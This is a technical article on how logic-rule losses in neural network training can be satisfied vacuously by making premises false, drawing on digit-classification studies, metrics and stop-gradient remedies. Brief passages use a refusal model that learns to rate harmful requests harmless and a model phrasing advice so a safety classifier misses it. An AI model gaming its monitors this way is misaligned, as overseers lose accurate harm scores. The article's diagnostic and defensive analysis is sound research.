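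The digit task produces such a start by design. None of the labelled images is a 6, so the classifier learns from the prediction loss never to answer "6". Takemura and Inoue trained one classifier without the rule. It recognised none of the 6s, but when the 6s were turned, it classified about two thirds of them as 9s. Because a digit classifier divides its probability among ten answers, the formula for the speeds is slightly different, but the consequent's speed still contains *c*².

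A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so neither *a* nor *u* can reach zero and end the process. In the long run both tend to zero. To see why, let *z* and *v* be the scores that produce *a* and *u*, so that *z* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) and *v* = ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)). Integrating the speed ratio gives a new constant to replace *a*² − *u*²:

(*z* + e^*z*) − (*v* + e^*v*).

The loss falls towards zero, roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so at least one of *a* and *u* must tend to zero. The score for that quantity then goes to minus infinity, and so does the other score, because the difference between them stays constant. Training therefore approaches the minimum from the 2019 paper, where the premise is false and the consequent is true.

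How long this takes depends heavily on the start. The step counts below are approximate and assume a step size of 1.

| Start | When *c* reaches | *a* has fallen to | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 40 |
| *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 1,600 |
| *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.02 | 0.03 | less than 0.000001 | 4 million |

In the last row, the consequent would eventually become true, but only after far more training than is practical. The consequent's update has strength *a*, so it gets almost no training once the premise collapses. Takemura and Inoue describe the same problem in the digit task, where a network that no longer classifies any turned image as a 9 gets no signal about what a 6 looks like.

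The first row shows that longer training improves the consequent while lowering the premise. Under direct adjustment, training from *c* = 0.5 stopped with *a* at 0.33. With sigmoid outputs it continues, and *a* falls to about 0.02 by the time *c* reaches 0.99. A developer who watched only *c* would see steady progress.

### Is control of the premise necessary?

If no update of the trained parameters can change *a* on an example, then *a* has the same value at the end of training as at the start, so training cannot have lowered it. The proof doesn't use gradients, so it holds for every training method. A rule can still be vacuous when the network doesn't control the premise, for instance when the data contain no harmful requests, but then training didn't make the premise false.

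A premise can be model-controlled even when a frozen classifier evaluates it. Suppose a language model has to follow the rule "if the reply gives medical advice, include a warning", and a frozen classifier decides whether a reply gives medical advice. The classifier's input is the language model's reply, so training can lower *a* by teaching the model to phrase its advice in ways that the classifier misses. The premise therefore passes the dependence test, which makes it model-controlled.

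Training can falsify the premise even if no gradient flows to it from the rule loss. Developers might detach the premise, train twenty copies of a model from different random seeds, and keep the copy with the lowest rule loss. The detached *a* still affects the value of that loss, so if *a* happened to drop on harmful requests in one run, the developers may pick that copy for that reason. Choosing among runs is itself a form of optimisation, and it can favour a false premise. It could not do so if annotators' labels supplied the premises. The dependence test therefore captures the necessary condition, while the gradient test identifies the narrower set of cases in which the rule loss pushes *a* down directly.

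### Is it sufficient?

Training may not falsify the premise much, even when the network controls it. Good starting values can be enough to keep *a* high. Under direct adjustment, a network that starts at *a* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.9 ends with *c* = 1 and *a* still above 0.94. Labels on the premise can also keep *a* high, although they failed to in the experiment with colours and shapes.

The network may also control only part of the premise. Suppose the premise of the refusal rule is "a keyword list matches the request, or the classifier labels it harmful". With the usual formula for "or", *a* is at least as large as the truth value of the keyword match. If that value is fixed at 1, the classifier cannot lower *a*. If it is a graded score fixed at 0.4, the classifier can lower *a* only to 0.4, and training can remove the remaining loss only by making the consequent true.

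Other rules can help too. He and colleagues mention Clark's completion, a standard logic programming technique that was meant to deal with negated premises. It gathers all the rules that lead to a conclusion and adds a rule that the conclusion holds only if one of their premises does.

For a single rule, completion amounts to adding the converse, "if C then A". The combined loss is

*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*),

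which is zero only if *a* and *c* are both 0 or both 1. A false premise with a true consequent, which satisfies the original rule, now incurs the full loss of 1, but making both false still costs nothing. With direct adjustment, descent now raises *a* whenever *c* is above one half, and raises *c* whenever *a* is. From *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, both values rise to 1, so the converse rule repairs the damage that the original rule would have done to the premise.

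From *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, however, both fall to 0. This is worse than with the original rule alone, which raised *c* to 0.47. The dividing line is still *a* + *c* = 1. Together, the two rules only require the premise and the consequent to agree, but a label on either one can determine whether both become true or both become false. If the original rule is "if it is blue, it is a circle" and annotators have marked a shape as a circle, the converse rule raises "blue" at full strength.

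The digit task provides experimental evidence that training does not always falsify a premise the network controls. Takemura and Inoue gave seven methods the same rule, and in each the network predicted the premise. DeepStochLog, which combines neural networks with probabilistic grammars, still identified 97.7% of the 6s, and Takemura and Inoue's own matrix-based method identified 92.3%. None of the other five identified more than 8%.

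Takemura and Inoue credit their method's success partly to giving each logical statement its own network output. But NeurASP, which also does this, recognised no 6s, while DeepStochLog succeeded with a different approach. Takemura and Inoue conclude that how a system represents statements and how it optimises them both matter, and that neither is enough alone. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from those of different starting values.

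The two successful methods also differ in what happened to the premise. With DeepStochLog, the classifier still labeled 65% of the turned 6s as 9s, close to the 67% for the classifier trained without the rule. With the matrix-based method, the figure was only 22%. This lower figure resembles the worked example that starts at *c* = 0.5, where the premise loses much of its value as the consequent becomes true, but final scores alone can't show that the rule loss caused the drop.

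The worked starting points also treat each example as having its own *a* and *u*. In a real network, examples share parameters, so the many small corrections from harmless requests can still lower *a* on a harmful request with a promising starting point. In 2019, van Krieken and colleagues found that premise updates averaged around 100 times the size of consequent updates in an image-recognition task with few labels.

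## Measuring vacuous satisfaction, and what the digit experiments found

The obvious measure of how well a network obeys a rule it was trained on is the satisfaction rate, the share of test examples on which the network's premise is false or its consequent true. A false premise alone satisfies the rule, so a network can score close to 100% without having learned anything from it.

Li and colleagues trained several classifiers on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with the upside-down rule in place of labels for the 6s. They also tested the classifiers on USPS, a different collection of digits. On the 6s in USPS, three of the methods each satisfied the rule 98.8% of the time, but one recognised 75.2% of the 6s and the other two recognised none.

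### What to report instead

A better report counts the four combinations of premise and consequent separately. It also needs test examples whose premise is known to be true from a source other than the network, such as annotators' labels. *Premise recall* is the share of these examples on which the premise detector (the part of the network that outputs *a*) marks the premise as true. *True-premise satisfaction* is the share on which the consequent is true. It doesn't depend on the detector's output, so a network can't raise it by marking the premise as false.

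Suppose developers test the refusal model on 1,000 requests, and annotators have marked 100 of them as harmful:

| Annotators' label | Flagged, refused | Flagged, answered | Not flagged, refused | Not flagged, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 18 | 2 | 12 | 68 |
| Harmless (900) | 4 | 6 | 10 | 880 |
| All (1,000) | 22 | 8 | 22 | 948 |

The model breaks the rule only when it flags a request as harmful and answers it anyway. This happens 8 times, so its satisfaction rate is 99.2%. Yet it flags only 20 of the 100 harmful requests (20% premise recall) and refuses only 30 of them (30% true-premise satisfaction).

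Measuring the satisfaction rate only on harmful requests doesn't fix it if the premise still comes from the detector. The model would satisfy the rule on 98 of the 100 harmful requests, including the 80 that the detector missed. Measuring only on flagged requests doesn't help much either. The model refuses 22 of those 30, or 73%, but this figure leaves out the 80 missed requests.

Premise recall also needs a baseline, ideally a network trained the same way without the rule. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, such a network classified 72.6% of turned 6s as 9s on MNIST but only 18.9% on USPS. Premise falsification can't explain the low USPS figure, because that network was trained without the rule. High recall can also mislead, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. On USPS, one classifier trained with the rule classified 91.2% of turned 6s as 9s but got only 25.6%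 of all digits right. Developers should therefore report false alarms alongside recall.

Any such count also depends on a cut-off. If a detector's scores on harmful requests fall from 0.95 to 0.55, its recall at a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't change, but the average value of *a* on those requests drops.

Engineers who verify hardware ran into the same problem in the 1990s. They use model checking, which tests whether a design obeys a specification in every possible run. A specification such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in a design that never sends a request. Beatty and Bryant (1994), in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, are usually credited with noticing this, under the name antecedent failure. Beer and colleagues introduced a systematic check in 1997. In their experience, about a fifth of specifications passed vacuously in the first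 runs on a new hardware design, and a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Kupferman and Vardi extended the check to a wider class of specifications in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Their method also generates an "interesting witness", here a run that satisfies the specification and contains a request. The nearest equivalent for a trained network is a test example with a true premise and a true consequent. If there are none, the network has probably learned nothing from the rule.

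### The unlabelled 6

Li and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the results of five runs. For the 6s in the test set, they report how often the rule held, how often its premise was false (the network did not classify the turned image as a 9), and how often its consequent was true (the network classified the upright image as a 6). These three rates are enough to calculate how often each combination of true or false premise and consequent occurred. With their own method, for example, the rates were 98.9%, 49.7% and 97.7%, so the premise was false and the consequent true on 49.7 + 97.7 − 98.9 = 48.5% of the 6s.

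| Training method | Premise true, 6 recognised | Premise true, 6 missed | Premise false, 6 recognised | Premise false, 6 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Primal-dual, version 1 | 0% | 55.8% | 0% | 44.2% |
| Primal-dual, version 2 | 0% | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0% | 22.0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| DL2 | 0% | 8.7% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Semantic Loss | 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0% |
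| Li and colleagues | 49.2% | 1.1% | 48.5% | 1.2% |

The network trained with DL2, whose loss for this rule is a product, satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the 6s but recognised none of them. With Semantic Loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, the network satisfied the rule on 97.0% and again recognised none. The network classified 72.6% of the turned 6s as 9s when trained without the rule, and 8.7% when trained with DL2. This drop from the network trained without the rule is much better evidence of premise falsification than a low final figure alone.

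The first primal-dual version failed differently. It still classified more than half of the turned 6s as 9s but did not then answer "6". This network mostly did not follow the rule, and its satisfaction rate of 44.2% shows this. The satisfaction rate is misleading only for networks that made the premise false.

DL2's classifier also shows why recall has to be measured on the images the rule uses. Its accuracy over all ten digits was 89.3%. About a tenth of the test images are 6s, so missing all of them accounts for nearly all of its errors, and it must still have recognised roughly nine out of ten genuine 9s. A developer who checked the premise on genuine 9s would have found nothing wrong, because the network had learned to reject turned 6s in particular.

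Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.8% for their method and in one place describe it as the result for class 6. It must be the accuracy over all ten digits, because the network trained without the rule scored 89.4% on the same measure even though it recognised no 6s. Their method scored 97.7% on the 6s alone.

### How the dual variables work

The method adds weights that training adjusts along with the network. Li and colleagues call them dual variables. An if-then rule needs two, one for "not A" and one for C, and they always add up to 1. Each part of the rule has a cost that measures how far it is from being true. If we simplify by taking *a* as the cost of "not A" and *u* as the cost of C, training goes through these steps:

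1. The weight on "not A", written τ, starts at one half, and C gets the remaining 1 − τ. The cost of the rule is τ*a* + (1 − τ)*u*.
2. A gradient step on the network's parameters lowers *a* with strength τ and raises *c* with strength 1 − τ.
3. The algorithm uses the average cost over the current batch of examples to rescale the rule's part of the loss, so nobody has to choose its weight by hand.
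4. A gradient step adjusts τ. The derivative of the cost with respect to τ is *a* − *u*, so τ falls when *a* is larger than *u*, and the next correction goes more to the consequent. When *u* is larger, τ rises, and the next correction goes more to the premise.

For rules joined by "and", the algorithm changes the weights in the opposite direction, so that the rule with the highest loss gets the most weight.

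Under the product loss, the consequent update shrinks as the premise falls. Here the update's strength is 1 − τ, so the consequent keeps getting corrections after *a* has dropped, at least until τ approaches 1.

Li and colleagues use an example to show the advantage of weighting the penalties over taking their minimum. A number *v* must satisfy "*v*² ≤ −1 or 3*v* ≥ 2", and only the second condition is possible. At *v* = 0 the penalties are 1 and 2. A loss that takes the smaller penalty uses only the impossible condition, whose penalty has zero slope at that point, so *v* never moves. A loss that weights both penalties equally has a slope of −1.5 there, so gradient descent raises *v* towards a solution.

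But the dual variables don't penalize vacuous satisfaction. Li and colleagues prove that once the weights have settled, the loss for an "or" statement equals the smallest loss among its parts. For an if-then rule, this is the smaller of *a* and *u*, the same as the Kleene-Dienes loss, so it is zero whenever the premise is false.

Suppose descent adjusts *a*, *c* and τ directly, in very small steps and at the same rate, from the two starting points in the previous section. From *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, the premise still falls to 0, but *c* reaches about 0.65, compared with 0.47 under the product loss. From *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the consequent becomes completely true, but the premise also falls to 0 instead of stopping at 0.33. If τ moves faster than *a* and *c*, the results are closer to those of Kleene-Dienes.

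On this simplified account, the digit task should favour the premise update. The classifier starts with *c* near zero, so *u* is larger than *a* and τ should rise. Li and colleagues report that on the 6s their weights gradually moved to the intended values instead. One plausible reason is that the examples share parameters. The labelled 9s make it hard for the network to stop classifying images that look like 9s as "9", while no label identifies an upright 6 as any other digit. If so, the method's success depends on the balance between the labels and the rule, and the method may fail if that balance changes.

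### Satisfaction rates in the later tasks

Li and colleagues went on to test the method on three tasks with other kinds of rules:

- **Handwritten formulas.** The network reads a formula from an image, and the rule forbids two operators in a row. In one version 2% of the training data had labels, and in the other 5%.
- **Shortest paths.** The network predicts distances in graphs with 15 points. The rules are that the distance from one point to another is the same in both directions, and that a detour through a third point is never shorter.
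- **Photographs.** The network sorts images from CIFAR-100 into 100 classes, which form 20 larger groups. The rule is that each group's probability must be 0% or 100%.

| Task | Measure | No rule | DL2 | Dual variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, 2% labelled | Accuracy | 57.4% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| | Satisfaction | 64.0% | 57.5% | 82.4% |
| Formulas, 5% labelled | Accuracy | 75.6% | 79.3% | 79.5% |
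| | Satisfaction | 81.5% | 86.6% | 92.8% |
| Shortest paths | Mean squared error | 8.90 | 14.21 | 7.09 |
| | Satisfaction | 43.9% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
| Photographs (ResNet50) | Accuracy | 46.6% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| | Satisfaction | 48.5% | 78.4% | 87.2% |

The dual variables gave the best result on every measure, although they beat DL2's accuracy by only 0.2 points when 5% of the formulas were labelled. The higher accuracy and lower error are good evidence that the method helps networks learn from rules.

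The satisfaction rates are weaker evidence, because a network can satisfy all three sets of rules without learning anything. A network that reads every symbol as a digit obeys the rule against two operators in a row. One that predicts a distance of zero between all points obeys both rules about paths, and one that is completely sure of the wrong group obeys the rule about photographs. In the path task, DL2 raised satisfaction from 43.9% to 65.3%, but the error grew by more than half. With the photographs, it raised satisfaction by 30 points but slightly lowered accuracy.

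For these tasks, Li and colleagues report only overall satisfaction, without the separate figures they gave for the two parts of the digit rule. We can therefore see how the networks satisfied the rule only in the digit task, and can't tell whether the dual variables also prevented easy solutions in the other three.

### Eight systems on the same task

Takemura and Inoue compared eight systems, one of them a plain classifier trained without the rule. Each system trained on 10,000 examples for five epochs, and the results are averages over ten runs. Each example contained a labelled image of a digit other than 6, an unlabelled 6, and the same 6 turned upside down. They also ran the reverse task, which removed the labels from the 9s and used the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 6, the image is a 9".

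| System | Turned 6s not read as 9s | 6s recognised | Turned 9s not read as 6s | 9s recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% | 31.2% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 96.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
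| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Takemura and Inoue | 77.7% | 92.3% | 97.9% | 65.6% |

Semantic Loss is the most extreme case, since it made the premise false on every 6 in the test set and classified none of them correctly. Takemura and Inoue explain that it moved probability away from "9" and spread it over the other digits without concentrating it on any one of them.

In He and colleagues' experiment with colours and shapes, most of the pressure on the premise came from examples whose premise was false. Here every image the rule applied to was a 6, so all the pressure came from examples whose premise should have been true. Neither source of pressure is necessary for premise falsification, so a developer can't prevent it just by removing the examples to which the rule doesn't apply.

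Takemura and Inoue don't report how often the premise and the consequent were true together, so their figures only put limits on how often each of the four combinations occurred. With their own method, the premise was false on 77.7% of the 6s, and the network recognised 92.3% of the 6s. It must have recognised at least 70.0% of the 6s while the premise was false. It recognised at most 22.3% while the premise was true, compared with between 62.7% and 65.0% for DeepStochLog.

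The averages may also hide differences between runs. The 7.8% for Logic Tensor Networks could mean that every run recognised a few 6s, or that one run in ten recognised most of them and the rest recognised none. The network's initial weights can determine which minimum training reaches, so the results of individual runs would be worth publishing.

### Why the dual variables failed in the second study

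Takemura and Inoue ran the dual-variable method with code from its original repository, but it recognised none of the 6s, compared with 97.7% in the original study. The two studies' results are much closer for the other methods they share. Semantic Loss and DeepProbLog recognised no 6s in either study, and the classifiers trained without the rule read similar shares of the turned 6s as 9s (72.6% and 67.0%).

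The studies used similar networks and the same optimiser and learning rate, but they differed in several other ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Takemura and Inoue |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | MNIST, without labels for the 6s | 10,000 examples, each with an unlabelled 6 |
| Epochs | 60 | 5 |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 where possible |
| Runs | 5 | 10 |

If Li and colleagues used all 60,000 training images in MNIST, their network received about 28,000 updates, compared with about 1,600 in the later study. Five epochs may be too few for a method that has to adjust its own weights as well as train the network. But undertraining doesn't fully explain the later study's result. Its network rejected the premise on 96.9% of the 6s, compared with 33.0% without the rule, so it had already moved a long way towards vacuous satisfaction. More training might have reversed this, since the consequent keeps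 getting corrections as long as τ is below 1.

The balance between labels and rule also differed. Takemura and Inoue paired every labelled image with an unlabelled 6, whereas only about one MNIST image in ten is a 6. Training therefore included more true-premise examples for each labelled 9 that might have protected the premise. Neither study varies these settings one at a time, so the cause of the failure is still unknown. To find it, someone could run the original code under both set-ups and record the four combinations after every epoch.

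So far, the evidence that dual variables prevent vacuous satisfaction comes from one set-up, in the study that introduced them. The later result shows that the method can fail under ordinary training conditions, though it doesn't show that the original finding was wrong.

The two systems also encode the rule differently, which might partly explain DeepStochLog's success on this task. The DeepProbLog program accepts a turned image if it reads as any digit other than 9, or if the upright image reads as 6, which is the original rule written out. The published part of the DeepStochLog program has a grammar rule that links a turned image read as 9 directly to the answer 6.

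### Recognising the 6 while rejecting the premise

Takemura and Inoue argue that their method pushes each statement close to true or false, so the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. Their results don't support this, because a clearly false premise satisfies the rule just as well as a clearly true consequent, and their network treated the premise as false for 77.7% of the 6s. The network did learn to recognise 6s, but it could have satisfied the rule without doing so.

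Takemura and Inoue's loss may explain why both things happened. They show that their matrix calculation combines statements as Łukasiewicz logic does. For the digit rule, the loss is −log(1 − max(0, *a* − *c*)). Training therefore moves *a* and *c* towards each other until they meet, which could easily leave the network with many recognised 6s and few accepted premises. This doesn't explain how *c* first moved away from zero, where a sigmoid or similar output responds very slowly.

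One could object that the network was right to reject the premise, because a turned 6 isn't really a 9. People often write the two digits differently, and even the classifier trained without the rule rejected a third of the turned 6s. The network's accuracy of 96.7% over all digits means that it still recognised at least about three quarters of the genuine 9s. It had therefore learned to tell most turned 6s from genuine 9s, which is arguably an improvement for a digit classifier.

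However, the rule's premise is about what the turned image looks like, and Takemura and Inoue themselves describe it as whether the image *appears* to be a 9. By that standard, the network trained with the rule often fails to recognize the premise when it holds, since it accepts only 22.3% of the turned 6s as 9s, compared with 67.0% without the rule. Showing the images to people without saying where they came from would settle how many look like 9s, and recall could then be measured only on those.

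The loss of the premise is even clearer on the mirror-image task. DeepStochLog, which had kept its premise almost intact on the 6s, classified 96.2% of the unlabelled 9s correctly but only 1.0% of the turned 9s as 6s, down from 81.9% without the rule. A system can therefore learn the consequent almost perfectly while losing the premise, even if it kept the premise on a very similar task.

Whether this matters depends on what else uses the premise. A digit classifier that can recognise upright digits doesn't need to read upside-down 6s as 9s. But in the refusal model, the developers might also use the harmfulness score to alert staff or to choose which conversations to review. A model that refused every harmful request but scored them all as harmless would pass a test of its refusals, but its scores would be useless for both purposes. If further training on other data then made the model less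 likely to refuse, the product loss would also do little to restore the refusals while *a* stayed close to zero.

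## Stopping the gradient at the premise

The rule loss lowers a true premise through the premise update, (1 − *c*) · ∂*a*/∂θ. The most direct remedy is to delete this term and keep the consequent update, so that the network can still learn from the rule to make C true. Developers can do this by detaching the predicted value *a*, rounding it to a hard yes or no, or taking it from a frozen or slowly updated copy of the network. Of these methods, only the frozen copy keeps *a* from changing.

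### Four versions of the remedy

When the prediction *a* is detached, the network still recomputes it at every step, but the program treats it as a constant when multiplying it by the shortfall. This removes only the direct path through which the rule loss can change *a*. Labels for the premise still train the detector, and so does any other rule that leaves *a* attached. Updating the consequent can also change *a* through the shared trunk. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in networks that estimate the value of many situations, where updating one estimate also changes others that share its parameters.

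In a detached rule loss, *a* is only a weight on the shortfall. *Cascading Circle Loss* (2026), which presents a method for ranking legal documents, gives an example of what can go wrong when a gradient passes through a weight. For a document with score *s* and target *r*, the loss contains the term −(*r* − *s*)*s*, in which the distance from the target weights the score. With *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, the score is too low, but the full derivative is 2*s* − *r* = 0.2, so descent lowers it further. With the weight detached, the derivative is −0.3, and descent raises the score as intended.

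A hard threshold replaces *a* with a gate *g*, which is 1 if *a* is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Unlike detaching, this changes the value of the loss as well as its gradient. At *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3, the loss rises from 0.56 to 0.7, and the update to the consequent has strength 1 instead of 0.8. At *a* = 0.4, the rule has no effect. Other losses can still move *a*, but this affects the gate only if *a* crosses 0.5. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore switches the rule off for that example, even though a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 changes nothing.

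Developers can freeze a copy of the detector and the trunk beneath it at some point in training and run that copy on the raw request. Later updates cannot change the copy's score for that request. The copy requires extra memory and an extra forward pass, and its mistakes are permanent. If it gives a harmful request a score of 0.1, the rule will train refusals on that request at a tenth of full strength, however much the live detector improves.

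A slowly updated copy is a compromise. Developers may, for example, replace the copy with the current network every few thousand steps. Reinforcement learning has long used such copies, called target networks, to supply the values an agent learns to predict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that learning may be unstable if the target changes at every step and can't progress if it never changes.

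In the other form, the copy's parameters are a moving average of the network's. At each step, the copy keeps a large share of its old parameters and takes the rest from the live network. In their video experiments for *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) raised this share from 0.998 to 0.9996 during training. At 0.998, a copy absorbs half of any lasting change in about 350 steps, and at 0.9996 in about 1,700. If the live detector permanently stops recognising some kind of harmful request, the copy eventually will too, so a moving average delays the effect on the rule but doesn't prevent it.

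Pseudo-labelling is an older use of the same technique. The saved prediction serves as the target, and no gradient passes through it, so the network can't lower the loss by changing the target to suit its current output.

### Why a hard threshold blocks the gradient

With a hard gate, the chain rule gives the premise's part of the gradient as

(1 − *c*) · ∂*g*/∂*a* · ∂*a*/∂θ.

The gate is flat on both sides of the cut-off, so the middle factor is 0 everywhere except at exactly 0.5, where the derivative doesn't exist. The product is therefore 0, however large the shortfall is.

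The straight-through estimator lets developers train through a threshold that would otherwise block the gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The simplest form of the estimator treats the threshold's derivative as 1. The paper calls the resulting gradient clearly biased but notes that it has the right sign for a single layer.

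A gradient with the right sign is a problem for a premise, because it lets training reduce the loss by lowering *a*. With the middle factor set to 1, the derivative with respect to *a* at *c* = 0.3 is 0.7, the same as in the ordinary product loss. The premise therefore gets the full update despite the hard gate.

*Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* adds a loss term that penalises broken rules. Suppose the network's rounded predictions break one of *m* rules of the form "if A then C", and no other broken rule involves A or C. The term's derivative is then 1/*m* for the premise and −1/*m* for the consequent, so gradient descent lowers the premise and raises the consequent equally strongly.

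Another part of that loss makes the network more confident in predictions that already satisfy a rule. Once a premise rounds to 0, the rule counts as satisfied, and this term pushes *a* down further. If the consequent also rounds to 0, the term lowers *c* as well, which the product loss never does. Labels or other rules may outweigh this pressure. The method classified 97.5% of handwritten digits correctly in an addition task, but that result doesn't test this risk, because the premise there is the labelled sum, which the network can't change.

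*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers use "straight-through estimator" for more than one method. Some replace the threshold's derivative with a constant, while others derive an estimate from a model of random on-off units. Developers therefore can't tell from the name alone whether a gate blocks the premise update, but they can check by computing the gradient of the rule loss with respect to *a* on a few examples that break the rule.

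### Cutting at the detector's output or its input

A stop-gradient can go on either side of the premise detector, and the two placements do different jobs. In the simplified refusal model, the lines look like this:

```
# Cut at the output
a = harm_head(h)
rule_loss = stop_gradient(a) * (1 - c)

# Cut at the input
a = harm_head(stop_gradient(h))
harm_loss = cross_entropy(a, label)
```

Stopping the gradient at the detector's output keeps the rule loss from training the detector. The detector's own loss, which compares *a* with annotators' labels, still trains the harmfulness head and the trunk.

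A stop-gradient at the detector's input keeps the detector's own loss from training the trunk. *LION-DG* (2026), a paper on networks with extra output heads, writes the gradient that a head's loss sends to the trunk as a product of three factors: the derivative of the loss with respect to the head's output, the head's weights, and the derivative of the trunk's output with respect to its parameters. A stop-gradient at the head's input sets the last factor to 0. *LION-DG* instead initializes the head's weights to 0, which also makes the product 0, but only until training changes those weights.

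| Where the cut is | Rule loss lowers *a* through the head | Rule loss lowers *a* through the trunk | Detector's own loss trains the trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output | No | No | Yes |
| Input | Yes | No | No |
| Both | No | No | No |

If a developer puts the stop-gradient one line too early, at the head's input instead of its output, the rule loss can't change the trunk through the detector, but it can still falsify the premise by lowering the detector's scores. With *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3, the loss has a derivative of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.112 with respect to the head's bias, so descent lowers the bias and therefore the score of every request.

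Cutting the gradient at the detector's input is also useful, because developers may want to add a detector to a finished language model without altering how the model writes. The detector then has to use features the trunk has learned for other purposes. With either cut, the gradient of the rule loss still reaches the trunk through the consequent.

### The dialogue tracker

In 2020, Altszyler and colleagues explicitly proposed this remedy for the dialogue tracker that learned price ranges from rules. They suggested freezing the premise of rules that carry the tracker's previous prediction forward.

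The paper's stated reason for stopping the gradient is that the tracker should learn to make the conclusion true when the premise holds, not to make the premise true. This reason isn't quite right, because the paper's own derivation shows that the rule loss only ever lowers the premise's value.

The tracker risks losing a preference the user has already stated. Suppose it gives "expensive hotel" a probability of 0.7 after one turn, the user then asks about parking, and the probability falls to 0.4. The carry-forward rule has a loss of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Training can reduce this loss by raising the new probability or by lowering the earlier one. Without price labels, only the rules triggered by the user's words could keep the earlier probability high.

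They trained the tracker with four different weights on the rule loss and measured its F1 score both on price ranges and on everything else it tracks, such as areas:

| Rule weight | F1 on price ranges | F1 on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | – | 0.817 |
| 10 | 0.093 | 0.823 |
| 30 | 0.493 | 0.697 (probably 0.832) |
| 100 | 0.521 | 0.832 (probably 0.697) |
| 300 | 0.436 | 0.581 |

The scores for weights 30 and 100 in the last column appear to be swapped in the published figures. Altszyler and colleagues write that a weight of 30 caused no significant loss on the other information, whereas 100 caused a notable drop (p = 0.06) and 300 a clear one (p = 0.004). They recommend 30 as the best compromise, which makes sense only if its score was 0.832, because otherwise a weight of 100 would have been better on both measures.

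A heavier weight therefore helped up to a point and then worsened the results in both columns. With three runs per weight, the exact turning point is uncertain. The experiment also can't show how much freezing helped, because Altszyler and colleagues did not train a tracker with unfrozen premises for comparison. They don't say which of their two freezing methods they used, the stop-gradient or the top choice.

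### No single loss to minimise

Detaching the premise has a mathematical side effect. If descent adjusts *a* and *c* directly, the software reports a gradient of 0 for *a* and −*a* for *c*. Suppose these were the derivatives of some function F(*a*, *c*). Then:

- ∂F/∂*a* = 0, so F depends only on *c*, and so does its slope.
- ∂F/∂*c* = −*a*, so the slope of F depends on *a*.

These contradict each other, so the detached update isn't the gradient of the rule loss or of any other function of *a* and *c*.

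A more general test compares cross-derivatives. In a true gradient, the rate at which the first component changes with *c* must equal the rate at which the second changes with *a*. For the ordinary rule loss, with components 1 − *c* and −*a*, both rates are −1. For the detached version, they are 0 and −1. *Same Loss, Different Gradients* (2026) finds the same kind of asymmetry in classifiers whose backward computation doesn't match their forward one. *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (2024) describes a training method for networks of hard logical rules that combines the hard network's error with the gradients of a smooth one, and notes that the result is not the gradient of any single loss.

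An update that treats some appearances of the network as constants is called a semi-gradient, a term from reinforcement learning. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) warn in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* that semi-gradient training could in principle cycle forever. The rule loss can't cause this by itself when *a* and *c* are separate, because its update is *a* times the gradient of the shortfall, so it always reduces the shortfall. A cycle would need feedback from *c* to *a*, for example through the trunk.

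What training looks for instead of a minimum is a resting point, where all the updates cancel. A small example shows the difference. Suppose annotators mark nine in ten requests of some kind as harmful, and training the model to be helpful adds a cost for refusing. A simple total loss is

(*a* − 0.9)² + *a*(1 − *c*) + ½*c*².

Without a stop-gradient, the updates cancel when 2(*a* − 0.9) + (1 − *c*) = 0 and *c* − *a* = 0, which gives *a* = *c* = 0.8. Detaching the premise removes the 1 − *c* term from the first equation, so the updates cancel at *a* = *c* = 0.9 instead. The detached version has the right harmfulness score and refuses more often, yet its total loss is higher, at 0.495 compared with 0.490.

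Stopping the gradient can be sound even though the updates no longer come from a single loss. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that turn random noise into images in a few steps. In a one-dimensional test where the correct spread was 1, training with a stop-gradient settled on the correct answer, while training without it settled on a spread of 0.41. According to the paper, its method works because the value inside the stop-gradient also appears elsewhere in the loss, where it still receives corrections, and not every stop-gradient has this advantage. A detached premise has this advantage only if something else trains the detector.

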